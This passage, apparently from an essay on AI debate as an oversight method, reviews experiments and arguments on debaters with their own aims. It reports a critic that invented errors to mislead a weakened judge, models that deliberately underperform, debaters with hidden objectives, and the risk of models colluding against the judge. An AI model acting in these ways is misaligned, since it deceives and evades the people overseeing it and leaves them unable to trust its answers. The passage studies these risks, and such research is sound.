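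The experiments also provide little evidence about debaters with aims of their own. Kenton and colleagues instructed a solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because right answers won more often. They call this a relatively mild test, and they did not test a model that had learned to misbehave. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented errors, and training did not stop this. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have begun testing small models that deliberately underperform, and their early results suggest that debate training may be slow to correct them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters could pursue hidden objectives.

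Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to prevent the collusion that Engels and colleagues warned about by starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge. This requires developers to know when models become that misaligned.
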